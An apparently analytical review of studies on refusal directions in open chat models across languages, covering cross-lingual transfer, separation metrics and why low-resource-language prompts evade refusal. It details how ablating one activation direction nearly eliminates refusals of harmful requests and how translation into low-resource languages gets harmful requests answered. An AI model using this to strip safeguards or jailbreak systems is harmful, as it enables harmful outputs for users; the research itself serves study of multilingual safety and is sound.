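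Removing the English direction did little damage to Llama's general abilities. Its refusal rate on English harmful prompts fell from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. As a control, the researchers removed two other harmful-minus-harmless vectors, computed at layers and tokens that their selection had rejected. Llama still refused 100% of harmful prompts without one of them and 55% without the other, and its MMLU score fell further both times. So removing an arbitrary vector of this kind isn't enough to stop refusals.

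Refusal directions also transfer from languages other than English. Wang and colleagues fitted directions on German, Chinese and Thai and removed each one in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Whichever direction they removed, compliance was close to or above 90% in every safety-aligned language. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. They tested these languages because English could have been a special case. The models saw more English than anything else in training, and other research suggests that they often process other languages through representations close to English, so a direction from English might have worked everywhere even if one from Thai worked only in Thai.

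Transfer between languages is much stronger evidence of a shared direction than the tests between harm categories. Joad and colleagues, for instance, fitted several directions that barely controlled refusal even for the kind of request they came from. In the language tests, the source directions work in their own language and in many others, and the transfer works both ways. Thai and German share neither a script nor a language family, so the result is unlikely to come from shared words.

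The Yoruba direction was the exception. Removing it had little effect in most languages in Llama and Qwen, but a larger effect in Gemma, which refuses Yoruba prompts more often than they do. Wang and colleagues conclude that a direction transfers only if it comes from a language in which the model reliably refuses harmful prompts.

Some replies counted as compliance gave no harmful help. In one of the paper's examples, the request was for a social media campaign that shames overweight people. After the intervention, Gemma's Korean reply was a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. The researchers say such cases are fairly rare. But if they are more common in some languages than in others, compliance rates will overstate how evenly the intervention works.

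They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding directions from English, German and Thai to the activations during harmful prompts. According to Anastasiia Ivanova, who repeated the work in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, compliance was near zero for most languages and noticeably higher for Yoruba, whichever language the direction came from. But as in Joad and colleagues' steering experiments, the models may simply have been refusing everything.

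### How parallel the directions are

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each language's selected direction and the difference in means of every other language, at every layer and template token. The similarity was high around the layer where they had extracted the direction, and it peaked at about layer 12 in Llama 3.1, at layers 15 to 19 in Qwen 2.5 and at layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2.

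The height of the peak is the evidence for a shared direction, but chance alignment at the template tokens and the translated prompts' shared topics, both described earlier, could also raise it. The peak's position isn't informative in itself, because representations drift from layer to layer, and even two directions from the same language will usually agree best when both come from the same layer.

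A contrast unrelated to refusal, such as questions about cooking minus questions about football, could measure the effect of topic. If it gave directions that were just as parallel across languages, the high cosines would reflect a general tendency of these models to represent translated sentences alike. That may well be the correct explanation, and it would fit the causal results, since a refusal mechanism that uses a shared representation of meaning would work in every language the model can process.

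### Whether weak separation explains the failures

Models answer many more harmful requests in some languages than in others, even if the refusal direction is shared. Wang and colleagues propose that the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, so the model often fails to distinguish them. In their plots, the harmful prompts that the model answered always lay between the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones.

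They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the points in the other group. Its silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score for the whole set is the average of the scores of its points. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. A point has a negative score when it lies closer to the other group than to its own.

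English has the highest score in all three models, as it should if the explanation is correct. The other languages are a better test because the models' refusal rates differ widely among them.

| Language | Llama, silhouette | Llama, compliance | Qwen, silhouette | Qwen, compliance | Gemma, silhouette | Gemma, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
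| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

The explanation works well in Gemma, where the five languages rank in the same order by silhouette score as by refusal rate, with Yoruba last on both. But it fails badly in Llama. Yoruba has the second-highest silhouette score (0.3165) and German the lowest (0.2182), yet Llama answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Yoruba also has the second-highest score in Qwen, so the silhouette score doesn't capture what goes wrong with Yoruba in either model.

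It might not, for two reasons. First, the silhouette depends only on distances between prompts, while refusal may depend on where the prompts lie. Suppose that English harmless prompts score 0 along the refusal direction, harmful ones score 4, and the model refuses above 2. If both groups score 3 lower in Yoruba, at −3 and 1, every distance between prompts stays the same, and so does the silhouette. The model still separates the two groups as well as before, but it now answers all the harmful prompts because 1 is below the threshold.

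The other reason is that distances add up differences in every coordinate, including thousands that may have nothing to do with harm. If two groups have centres a distance $D$ apart and scatter independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ coordinates, the silhouette is roughly

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2n\sigma^2}{D^2 + 2n\sigma^2}}$$

With $D = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, as in the opening section's example, this gives 0.13 for 100 coordinates and 0.004 for 4,096. A score along the line between the centres would still separate the groups almost without error in both cases. A language can therefore have a low silhouette just because its prompts vary more in irrelevant ways, which may be true of German in Llama.

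Later results are mixed. Aziz and colleagues found that harm can often still be read from a model's activations in languages where refusal fails. In *Minionese*, however, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that silhouette scores do fall in languages with less training data when they are computed only on the part of the activations that reflects harm.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence that position matters within a language. For each of six languages, they took the model's average activation on harmful prompts it answered and subtracted its average activation on harmful prompts it refused. Both sets are harmful, so most of what the model represents about harm should cancel out. Subtracting the resulting vector from the activations for answered prompts lowered compliance from 100% to 0–25% in every language and model. Adding it to those for refused prompts raised compliance from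 0% to 21–100% in Llama, but only to 20–38% in the other two models. Some of these figures probably rest on very few prompts. For example, Gemma answered only about eight of the 572 German test prompts.

### Three languages with less data

Of the fourteen languages in PolyRefuse, Yoruba is the only one that clearly lacks the text and software that language technology depends on. It is also the only one whose direction failed to transfer, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the failure was peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova added three languages and repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B:

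- Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian
- Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mostly in Russia
- Tajik, a close relative of the Persian spoken in Iran, written in Cyrillic

A common scale classes languages from 0 to 5 by their resources for language technology. Belarusian and Thai are in class 3, Yoruba is in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers, while Belarusian, one class higher, has about 5 million.

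Without steering, Qwen answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, so it rarely refused in the last two languages.

This creates a ceiling problem for ablation. In Belarusian, removing a refusal direction can raise compliance by up to 75 percentage points. In Tajik it can't raise it by more than 8, so even a perfect intervention looks feeble, and a useless one leaves a compliance rate of 92% that looks like success. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was available:

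$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. The normalized effect $\Delta$ is 1 if the intervention eliminates every remaining refusal, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it makes the model refuse more often.

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.998, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.998 - 0.247}{1 - 0.247} \approx 1.00$$

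Removing the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowered compliance from 0.879 to 0.722:

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} \approx -1.30$$

The next table gives the compliance rate for every combination, with the normalized effect in brackets, worked out from the published rates.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
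| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.93) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The direction from Belarusian works much like the one from English, although the model answers a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian. It stops nearly all refusals in both languages. It has little effect only on Bashkir, where the 95% confidence interval, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the unsteered rate. A direction can therefore transfer even when it comes from a language in which the model refuses inconsistently.

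The directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik did not work in those languages. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably controls refusal in any language seems fair for Bashkir, but the Tajik direction, though weak, has more effect than that summary suggests. Removing it raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, and both changes are far larger than the confidence intervals.

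### Reading the normalized effect

Dividing by the available room magnifies small changes in languages with little room. One percentage point of compliance equals 0.01 on the normalized scale in English, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. With 572 prompts, Bashkir's unsteered rate is uncertain by almost 3 points either way, or about 0.2 on that scale, so differences such as that between 0.06 and 0.13 are too small to be meaningful.

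The scale is also asymmetric. The highest possible value is 1 in every language, but the lowest is −0.05 in English and below −7 in Bashkir, where the model already answers far more prompts than it refuses. The Bashkir value of −1.30 therefore corresponds to a moderate fall of 16 percentage points in the answer rate.

That fall is real, though, and it needs an explanation, because removing a refusal direction should not make a model refuse more. The Bashkir direction might point partly the wrong way, or it might contain something the model needs to answer in Bashkir at all, so that removing it produces confused replies that WildGuard counts as refusals.

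The fitting method could cause either problem in a language with so few refusals. If Ivanova kept the filter that Wang and colleagues used, and Qwen leaned towards refusing about as often as it refused in the test, roughly 31 Bashkir and 21 Tajik prompts out of 260 would have passed the filter. The list of refusal tokens could also go wrong. In the original method, it contains the words that most distinctively open replies to harmful prompts. In Bashkir, about seven out of eight such replies are answers rather than refusals, so the list could consist of words that open answers. The filter would then favour the wrong prompts, and the choice of direction would favour the wrong vector, because both depend on that list.

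The English row of the table supports this reading. Removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik, so when Qwen refuses in those languages, it evidently relies on something that the English direction captures. The refusal mechanism seems to be shared, rather than separate or absent, but Bashkir lacks the data needed to find it from that language alone. This also explains why the transfer is one-way.

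Applying the same correction to the original Yoruba results gives a normalized effect of about 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B, where removing the English direction raised compliance from 57% to 87%. That is substantial, but it is lower than the English direction's effect in Bashkir or Tajik in Qwen 14B, and it falls short of the "near-perfect effectiveness" that Wang and colleagues claim for transfer in general. In Llama, Yoruba compliance starts at 83%, so a raw rate above 90% after ablation is weak evidence of transfer without this correction.

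Adding the direction avoids the ceiling in these languages, because the model gives many answers that could turn into refusals. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding it therefore turned nearly all the Belarusian answers into refusals, but only about half of those in the other two languages.

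Ivanova takes this as a sign that the English direction has limited power where the model's representations are poorly aligned with English. A simpler explanation may be that harmful prompts in Bashkir start further below the point at which the model refuses, so adding the direction at the same strength moves fewer of them past it. The direction could then be equally valid in both languages but need more strength in Bashkir.

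### Agreement at other layers

Wang and colleagues reported roughly parallel refusal directions in every language they plotted, including Yoruba. In Qwen 2.5 14B, Ivanova found that only the Belarusian direction was roughly parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where she read the activations, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English direction, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from the English one.

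Agreement between Bashkir and English peaked around layers 35 to 40, later than the layer she used. For Tajik it peaked earlier, around layers 20 to 25, and the shift was less pronounced. Measuring every language at the layer that suits English can therefore miss agreement at other layers.

However, a late peak is hard to interpret. The model may need more layers to turn Bashkir prompts into a representation it shares with English. By layer 35 or 40, the model may also be preparing the first words of its reply, so the peak could reflect similar openings instead of a similar decision. Choosing the best match from all the layers will also give a higher cosine than using any fixed layer, even for noisy directions. Intervening at the later layers would help distinguish these possibilities.

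The angles between directions failed to predict behaviour in another case too. At layer 30 the Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular to the English one, yet removing it nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian, whose own direction is close to the English one. As with the perpendicular direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found, removing the Tajik direction may have had its effect at other layers.

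The silhouette scores fit the idea of weak separation better here than they did in Llama. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046, which matches the order of refusal rates except that Tajik and Bashkir are swapped. But in the smaller Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested, Yoruba's score was more than three times as high, at 0.288, even though that model answered more Yoruba requests. Silhouette scores may be useful for ranking languages within some models, but they don't work as a scale for comparing models.

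### Prompts that began in English

Ivanova's results come from one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, so the asymmetry she found could be peculiar to it. Wang and colleagues found weaker transfer from Yoruba in two of their models, which suggests that it isn't, but Gemma was a partial exception in their study. Three additional languages are also a small sample for generalizing about the thousands that have little digital text.

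Machine translation affects both studies. Ivanova reviewed the translations by hand, but isn't a native speaker of Belarusian, Tajik or Bashkir and relied on fluency in Russian and a background in Turkish and Persian. Knowing Russian helps a lot with Belarusian, as Persian does with Tajik. The review is least certain for Bashkir, which also has the strangest results.

Translation can change the form of a request as well as its meaning. The prompt about shaming overweight people is a command in English. The German version printed by Wang and colleagues is an infinitive phrase, roughly "to start a campaign", and the Korean one is a statement that someone is creating such a campaign. Two of the three Bashkir prompts that Ivanova prints use a verbal noun, closer to "creating a campaign", while the corresponding Belarusian and Tajik versions are commands. A model may be less likely to refuse something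 that isn't phrased as a request. Gemma refused the German and Korean versions, but wording strongly affected the classifiers in *False Sense of Security*. Checking the meaning by back-translation could easily miss a change in form.

The prompts also reflect an English-language idea of what counts as harmful. One that Ivanova translated is a request for a defamatory article about a US president. A set translated from English would never include a slur, scam or political taboo specific to Bashkortostan or Nigeria. The experiments show that one direction controls refusal of the same requests in different languages. They do not test whether it also controls refusal of the harms that speakers of those languages would think of first, because none of the seventeen languages except English has prompts originally written in it.

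## Why harmful requests are answered in languages with little training data

A chat model can refuse nearly every harmful request in English and still answer most of the same requests in Tajik or Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak separation, meaning that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. This would be an *upstream* failure, one where the harm signal is weak or missing. Other researchers argue that the failure is *downstream*, meaning that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

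An upstream failure would limit how far the harmfulness direction extends across languages, but with a downstream failure, languages could fully share the direction and differ only in what later layers do with it.

Four 2026 studies of open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters are relevant to the dispute. The size of the gap varies. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating harmful prompts into four low-resource languages seldom produced harmful replies. Only a DeepSeek model gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

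### A shared direction with a fixed threshold

Aziz and colleagues argue that the cause is a failure to act. They tested three chat models in 23 languages, which they grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages have more than 1% each, and seven medium-resource languages have between 0.1 and 1%. The six low-resource languages, with less than 0.1% each, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

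| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The researchers fitted a single harmfulness direction to last-token activations from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal in those languages depends on it. They then scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. The AUROC for telling harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored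 lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

A simple model shows how a small drop in scores can cause a large drop in refusals. Suppose that scores in every language scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of $\mu_H$ for harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ for harmless ones. The model refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold $\tau$, which is the same for all languages. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, then

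$$\text{refusal rate} = \Phi(\mu_H - \tau), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

The threshold affects the refusal rate but not the AUROC. With $\tau = 2.8$, the averages below roughly reproduce the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured.

| | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmful prompts refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 0 | 4 | 88% | 0.998 |
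| Low-resource language | 0 | 2.65 | 44% | 0.97 |

The average harmful score falls by a third and refusals fall by half, but the AUROC hardly changes.

If this account is right, adding the direction should make up the shortfall. In the example, adding 1.35 to every score in the low-resource language brings its refusal rate back to 88%. Aziz and colleagues recovered many refusals this way, and languages with less data needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate. The partial recovery that Ivanova saw in Bashkir and Tajik fits the same pattern.

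The direction should also remain useful as a classifier once the threshold is adjusted for the language. A threshold set on high-resource languages often misclassified low-resource prompts, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting it with one or two harmful and one or two harmless prompts from the language often helped. This usually worked better than fitting a new direction to the same prompts, though a direction fitted to so few prompts would be noisy even if the language had a clear harm signal.

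### When adding the direction doesn't restore refusal

Aziz and colleagues next added the harmfulness direction only to prompts that a classifier labelled harmful. They added enough to move a typical low-resource prompt into the range of harmful prompts in high-resource languages. After they calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, up from 43.9%. This was still about 20 percentage points below the rate in high-resource languages without steering.

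They divided the harmful requests that the models still answered into two groups.

| Model | Classifier labelled the request harmless | Direction added, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The fixed-threshold account fits Gemma well, since Gemma nearly always refused once the researchers added the direction. It fits Qwen much less well. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts as harmful, but Qwen still answered 52.1% of all the harmful prompts after the researchers added the direction. Either the later layers respond less to the direction in Amharic, or many of the replies are garbled, which the judge model was instructed to count as non-refusals.

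Some of the refusals in these languages may have little to do with harm. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, the rates were 4.4% and 5.4%. Human annotators checked 600 replies in the low-resource languages and agreed with the judge on 92.5%, but about 22% of the replies that the judge labeled as refusals were not refusals. The true refusal rates may therefore be lower than those in the table.

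The high AUROC is also weaker evidence of harm detection than it seems, because the harmful and harmless prompts still differ in topic after translation. A direction that partly represents topic could separate them even in a language where the model barely detects harm.

The lower scores have a different problem, because the direction comes from the last token and so probably contains the decision to refuse as well as the harm. If it does, a low score in Yoruba partly reflects that the model isn't about to refuse, so it can't fully explain why the model doesn't refuse. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text, as Zhao and colleagues did, would reduce this circularity.

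### Sorting failures by language and layer

In Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues gave each of 385 harmful prompts a harmless partner with nearly the same wording. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence against a group with a request for a letter encouraging peace towards it. The pairing removes much of the difference in topic and form between harmful and harmless prompts. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

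Their lowest tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. With plain translation, average compliance in these languages was almost 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. In the highest tier, which includes English, Llama's average was about 8%.

The researchers trained a linear classifier for each language and layer to separate harmful prompts from their harmless partners. In the top three language tiers, its AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen answered 96% of harmful requests and Aya 95%. This is evidence that a model can represent harm and still answer, and it is stronger evidence than a high AUROC on unmatched prompts would be, because the harmful and harmless prompts are closely matched.

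In the lowest tier, by contrast, the AUROC for Yoruba and Zulu fell towards 0.5 in late layers in all three models. Ifebi and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the harm representation. But if the fall occurs only in late layers, the models may represent the harm in earlier layers and then either lose the signal or encode it in a less accessible form.

To sort the failures, they compared the strength of the harm representation with the strength of the refusal signal in each language at each layer. The refusal signal is the activation's score along an English direction, computed as the average for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones:

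$$\hat r \cdot x > \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.95$$

A combination of language and layer counts as upstream if the harm representation is too weak to trigger refusal, downstream if the model represents harm well but something suppresses the refusal signal, and mixed if both the harm representation and the refusal signal are weak. Most combinations were mixed in all three models. A small number in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. These results count combinations, not requests, so they don't measure the share of harmful answers due to each cause.

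Much of the apparent conflict between the absence of downstream failures and Aziz and colleagues' findings comes from definitions. Ifebi and colleagues describe the mixed cases as those where harm is represented but the refusal signal stays below the threshold. Aziz and colleagues would call that a failure to act. The low-resource language in the numerical example above has a weaker harm signal and too small a refusal signal, so it would count as mixed under the first scheme and as a failure to act under the second.

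The boundaries between the categories are also somewhat arbitrary. A threshold of 0.95 isn't comparable across models, because their activations have different scales. Along the main direction that Ifebi and colleagues fitted, the average harmful English prompt scored higher than the average harmless one by 9.7 in Qwen and 2.8 in Llama. If they applied the threshold to raw scores, it equals about a tenth of the gap in Qwen and a third in Llama.

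Averaged over the languages other than English, the gap was 5.3 in Qwen (55% of the English gap), 3.8 in Aya (62%) and 0.75 in Llama (27%). Llama kept the smallest share of its English gap and also answered harmful requests most often in the lowest tier, as expected under the fixed-threshold account. In that tier, the gap was close to zero in all three models.

Ifebi and colleagues also fitted four further directions perpendicular to the main one. The gaps along these were near zero or negative outside English, so they conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. In English, small gaps were almost inevitable with their method, because the gap along any direction is the component of the difference in means along it. Once the main direction accounts for most of that difference, little of it remains along perpendicular directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that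 a direction with no such gap can still control refusal, so ruling out further shared directions would require interventions in several languages.

In their comparison across languages, a stronger harm signal at the end of the user's text went with a *weaker* refusal signal at the end of the template in Aya (a correlation of −0.79) and Llama (−0.68). This is hard to reconcile with any simple path from harm to refusal, which would produce a positive correlation. Only Qwen had one (+0.53). The comparison may partly measure punctuation and word endings, because the last token of the user's text varies between languages and, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found, that token can strongly affect harm scores.

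### A harm direction that doesn't point towards refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Kompella and Mahajan, makes a stronger claim for downstream failure. They studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture of experts, so most of its layers contain 128 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only 6 of them.

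The researchers computed a harm direction for each language from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a matching harmless one. At layer 11 of 19, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The middle layers also carry the least information about the prompt's language. A classifier identified the language from the activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing.

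The researchers computed the change that accompanies refusal by subtracting the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused ones, at the point where the model commits to refusing or answering. The harm direction was nearly perpendicular to this change, with a cosine no higher than 0.10 at any layer. The change was largest near the model's last layers, growing from a length of 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. The cosine may be low partly because the two measurements come from different tokens. The researchers measured the harm direction while the model was processing the prompt and the refusal change during its reply.

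The harm direction still influences refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the harm direction in only one pass through the network made a refusal word more likely in the next few layers, but this increase had disappeared by the output. They conclude that the refusal builds up over many steps of generation. The harm direction can thus cause refusal without matching the refusal direction, because later layers compute something new from the harm signal.

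The shared harm signal leads to refusal less often in the Indian languages, and Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this is because the late layers handle the signal with different experts in each language. They listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. At layer 18, it shared none to two, about what chance would give. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers did not test whether rerouting tokens to the English experts would restore refusal.

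Another intervention gives more direct evidence that the model's refusal mechanism works in these languages. In the last layer, the attention step makes refusal less likely. Halving its contribution made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. The model was evidently already close to refusing many of these harmful requests, so it probably hadn't missed the harm in them altogether.

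But detection isn't equally strong in every language. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. At a cosine of 0.90 between the English and Indian-language directions, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction is only 53 to 60% as large in the Indian languages as in English. This smaller difference could contribute to the lower refusal rates, as the fixed-threshold account describes, even though the directions are almost parallel.

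The findings may not extend to languages like Yoruba in Llama, because Sarvam was built for Indian languages, which are hardly low-resource for this model. Sarvam also writes its reasoning mostly in English, which may help the added harm direction take effect during the reply. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts without a reasoning trace, also complied more often in the Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%) and showed the same loss of overlap between experts. The researchers did not repeat the test of steering throughout the reply on Qwen.

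### An English direction on African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to denying that languages share the refusal direction at all. The study tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them in more natural and locally familiar terms. This partly addresses earlier work's reliance on translated prompts, although the rewriting was sometimes slight. In one Swahili prompt about opening a fake bank account, the only change was a different word for "fake".

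At layer 16, the researchers subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from that for harmful ones, in English ($r_{en}$) and in each African language ($r_\ell$). They then measured how much of the English difference remained in the other language:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} = \cos(r_{en}, r_\ell)\,\frac{|r_\ell|}{|r_{en}|}$$

It is 100% if the two differences are identical, and it is negative if harmful prompts score lower than safe ones along the English direction. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for literal translations and the second is for the rewritten prompts.

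| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Its cosine with English was 0.46, compared with at most 0.14 elsewhere. The published figures also imply that the difference vectors in the African languages were 28 to 61% as long as the English ones, so they would have retained no more than 61% even if they had been parallel to the English ones.

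A classifier trained on English prompts separated safe from harmful ones very well in English, but usually gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being harmful. It did better on Swahili in Llama and, at some layers, on Amharic in Qwen and Mistral. In Mistral it also gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability, even though the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. These probabilities are hard to interpret without the corresponding ones for safe prompts, since a classifier that rated all Swahili text as probably harmful would also give harmful prompts a high probability.

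Local wording made little difference. The cosine between the literal and rewritten versions ranged from 0.95 to 0.996, and the retained component changed by less than 4 percentage points in every case. The comparison somewhat overstates their similarity because both versions use the same safe prompts. Still, the English signal was already weaker in these languages with literal translations.

### Which differences explain the conflict

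The results of Aziz and colleagues conflict with those of Oppong and colleagues for Amharic and Swahili, which both groups tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Oppong and colleagues found a retained component of −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. That would normally give an AUROC below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs well above 0.5 in every language.

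Both studies used the same models and languages, so those can't explain the conflict. The choice of layer might explain it in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It is a less likely explanation in Qwen, where they used neighbouring layers, 15 and 16. Fitting the direction on ten high-resource languages instead of English alone probably matters little too, since Wang and colleagues found that such directions are roughly parallel.

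The safe prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same everyday instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their English safe prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those for the other languages from two other datasets. Each of their directions therefore includes differences between datasets, which vary by language.

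Suppose that harm adds the same vector $h$ in English and Twi, but that the difference between datasets adds a vector three times as long, in perpendicular directions for the two languages. Then the cosine between the fitted directions is

$$\frac{|h|^2}{|h|^2 + 9|h|^2} = 0.1$$

A researcher would find almost no agreement, even though the languages share the harm vector completely. Aziz and colleagues' translated prompts share topics across languages, which biases their comparison toward agreement. The true degree of sharing probably lies between the two results.

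Ifebi and colleagues, like Kompella and Mahajan, used matched prompts, which avoid most of this problem, but the two studies' results also differ. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, whereas Ifebi and colleagues report angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the harm representations of English and other well-resourced languages, and about 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource tier. Layer depth is unlikely to explain the difference, because the angles Ifebi and colleagues measured were fairly stable across layers.

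The method used by Ifebi and colleagues probably explains part of the gap between the two results. They compared the weights of trained classifiers, while Kompella and Mahajan used differences in means. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, very different classifiers can separate the same prompts perfectly, so their weights can lie far apart even when they capture the same distinction. The angles of 40 to 65 degrees for languages such as Spanish and German, where refusal directions transfer almost completely, suggest that the classifier method overstates the differences. The rest of the gap could come from the choice of languages, since Sarvam's training covers all six of its test languages well.

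All four studies found a smaller harm signal along the English or high-resource direction in languages with less training data. Where the model still separates matched prompts well, as in Swahili, the evidence suggests that the signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, there is stronger evidence that the failure occurs upstream. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds some causal support for a mechanism shared across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, disabling connections between neurons that English and another language both use for refusal led to many more harmful answers, while disabling random connections had little effect.

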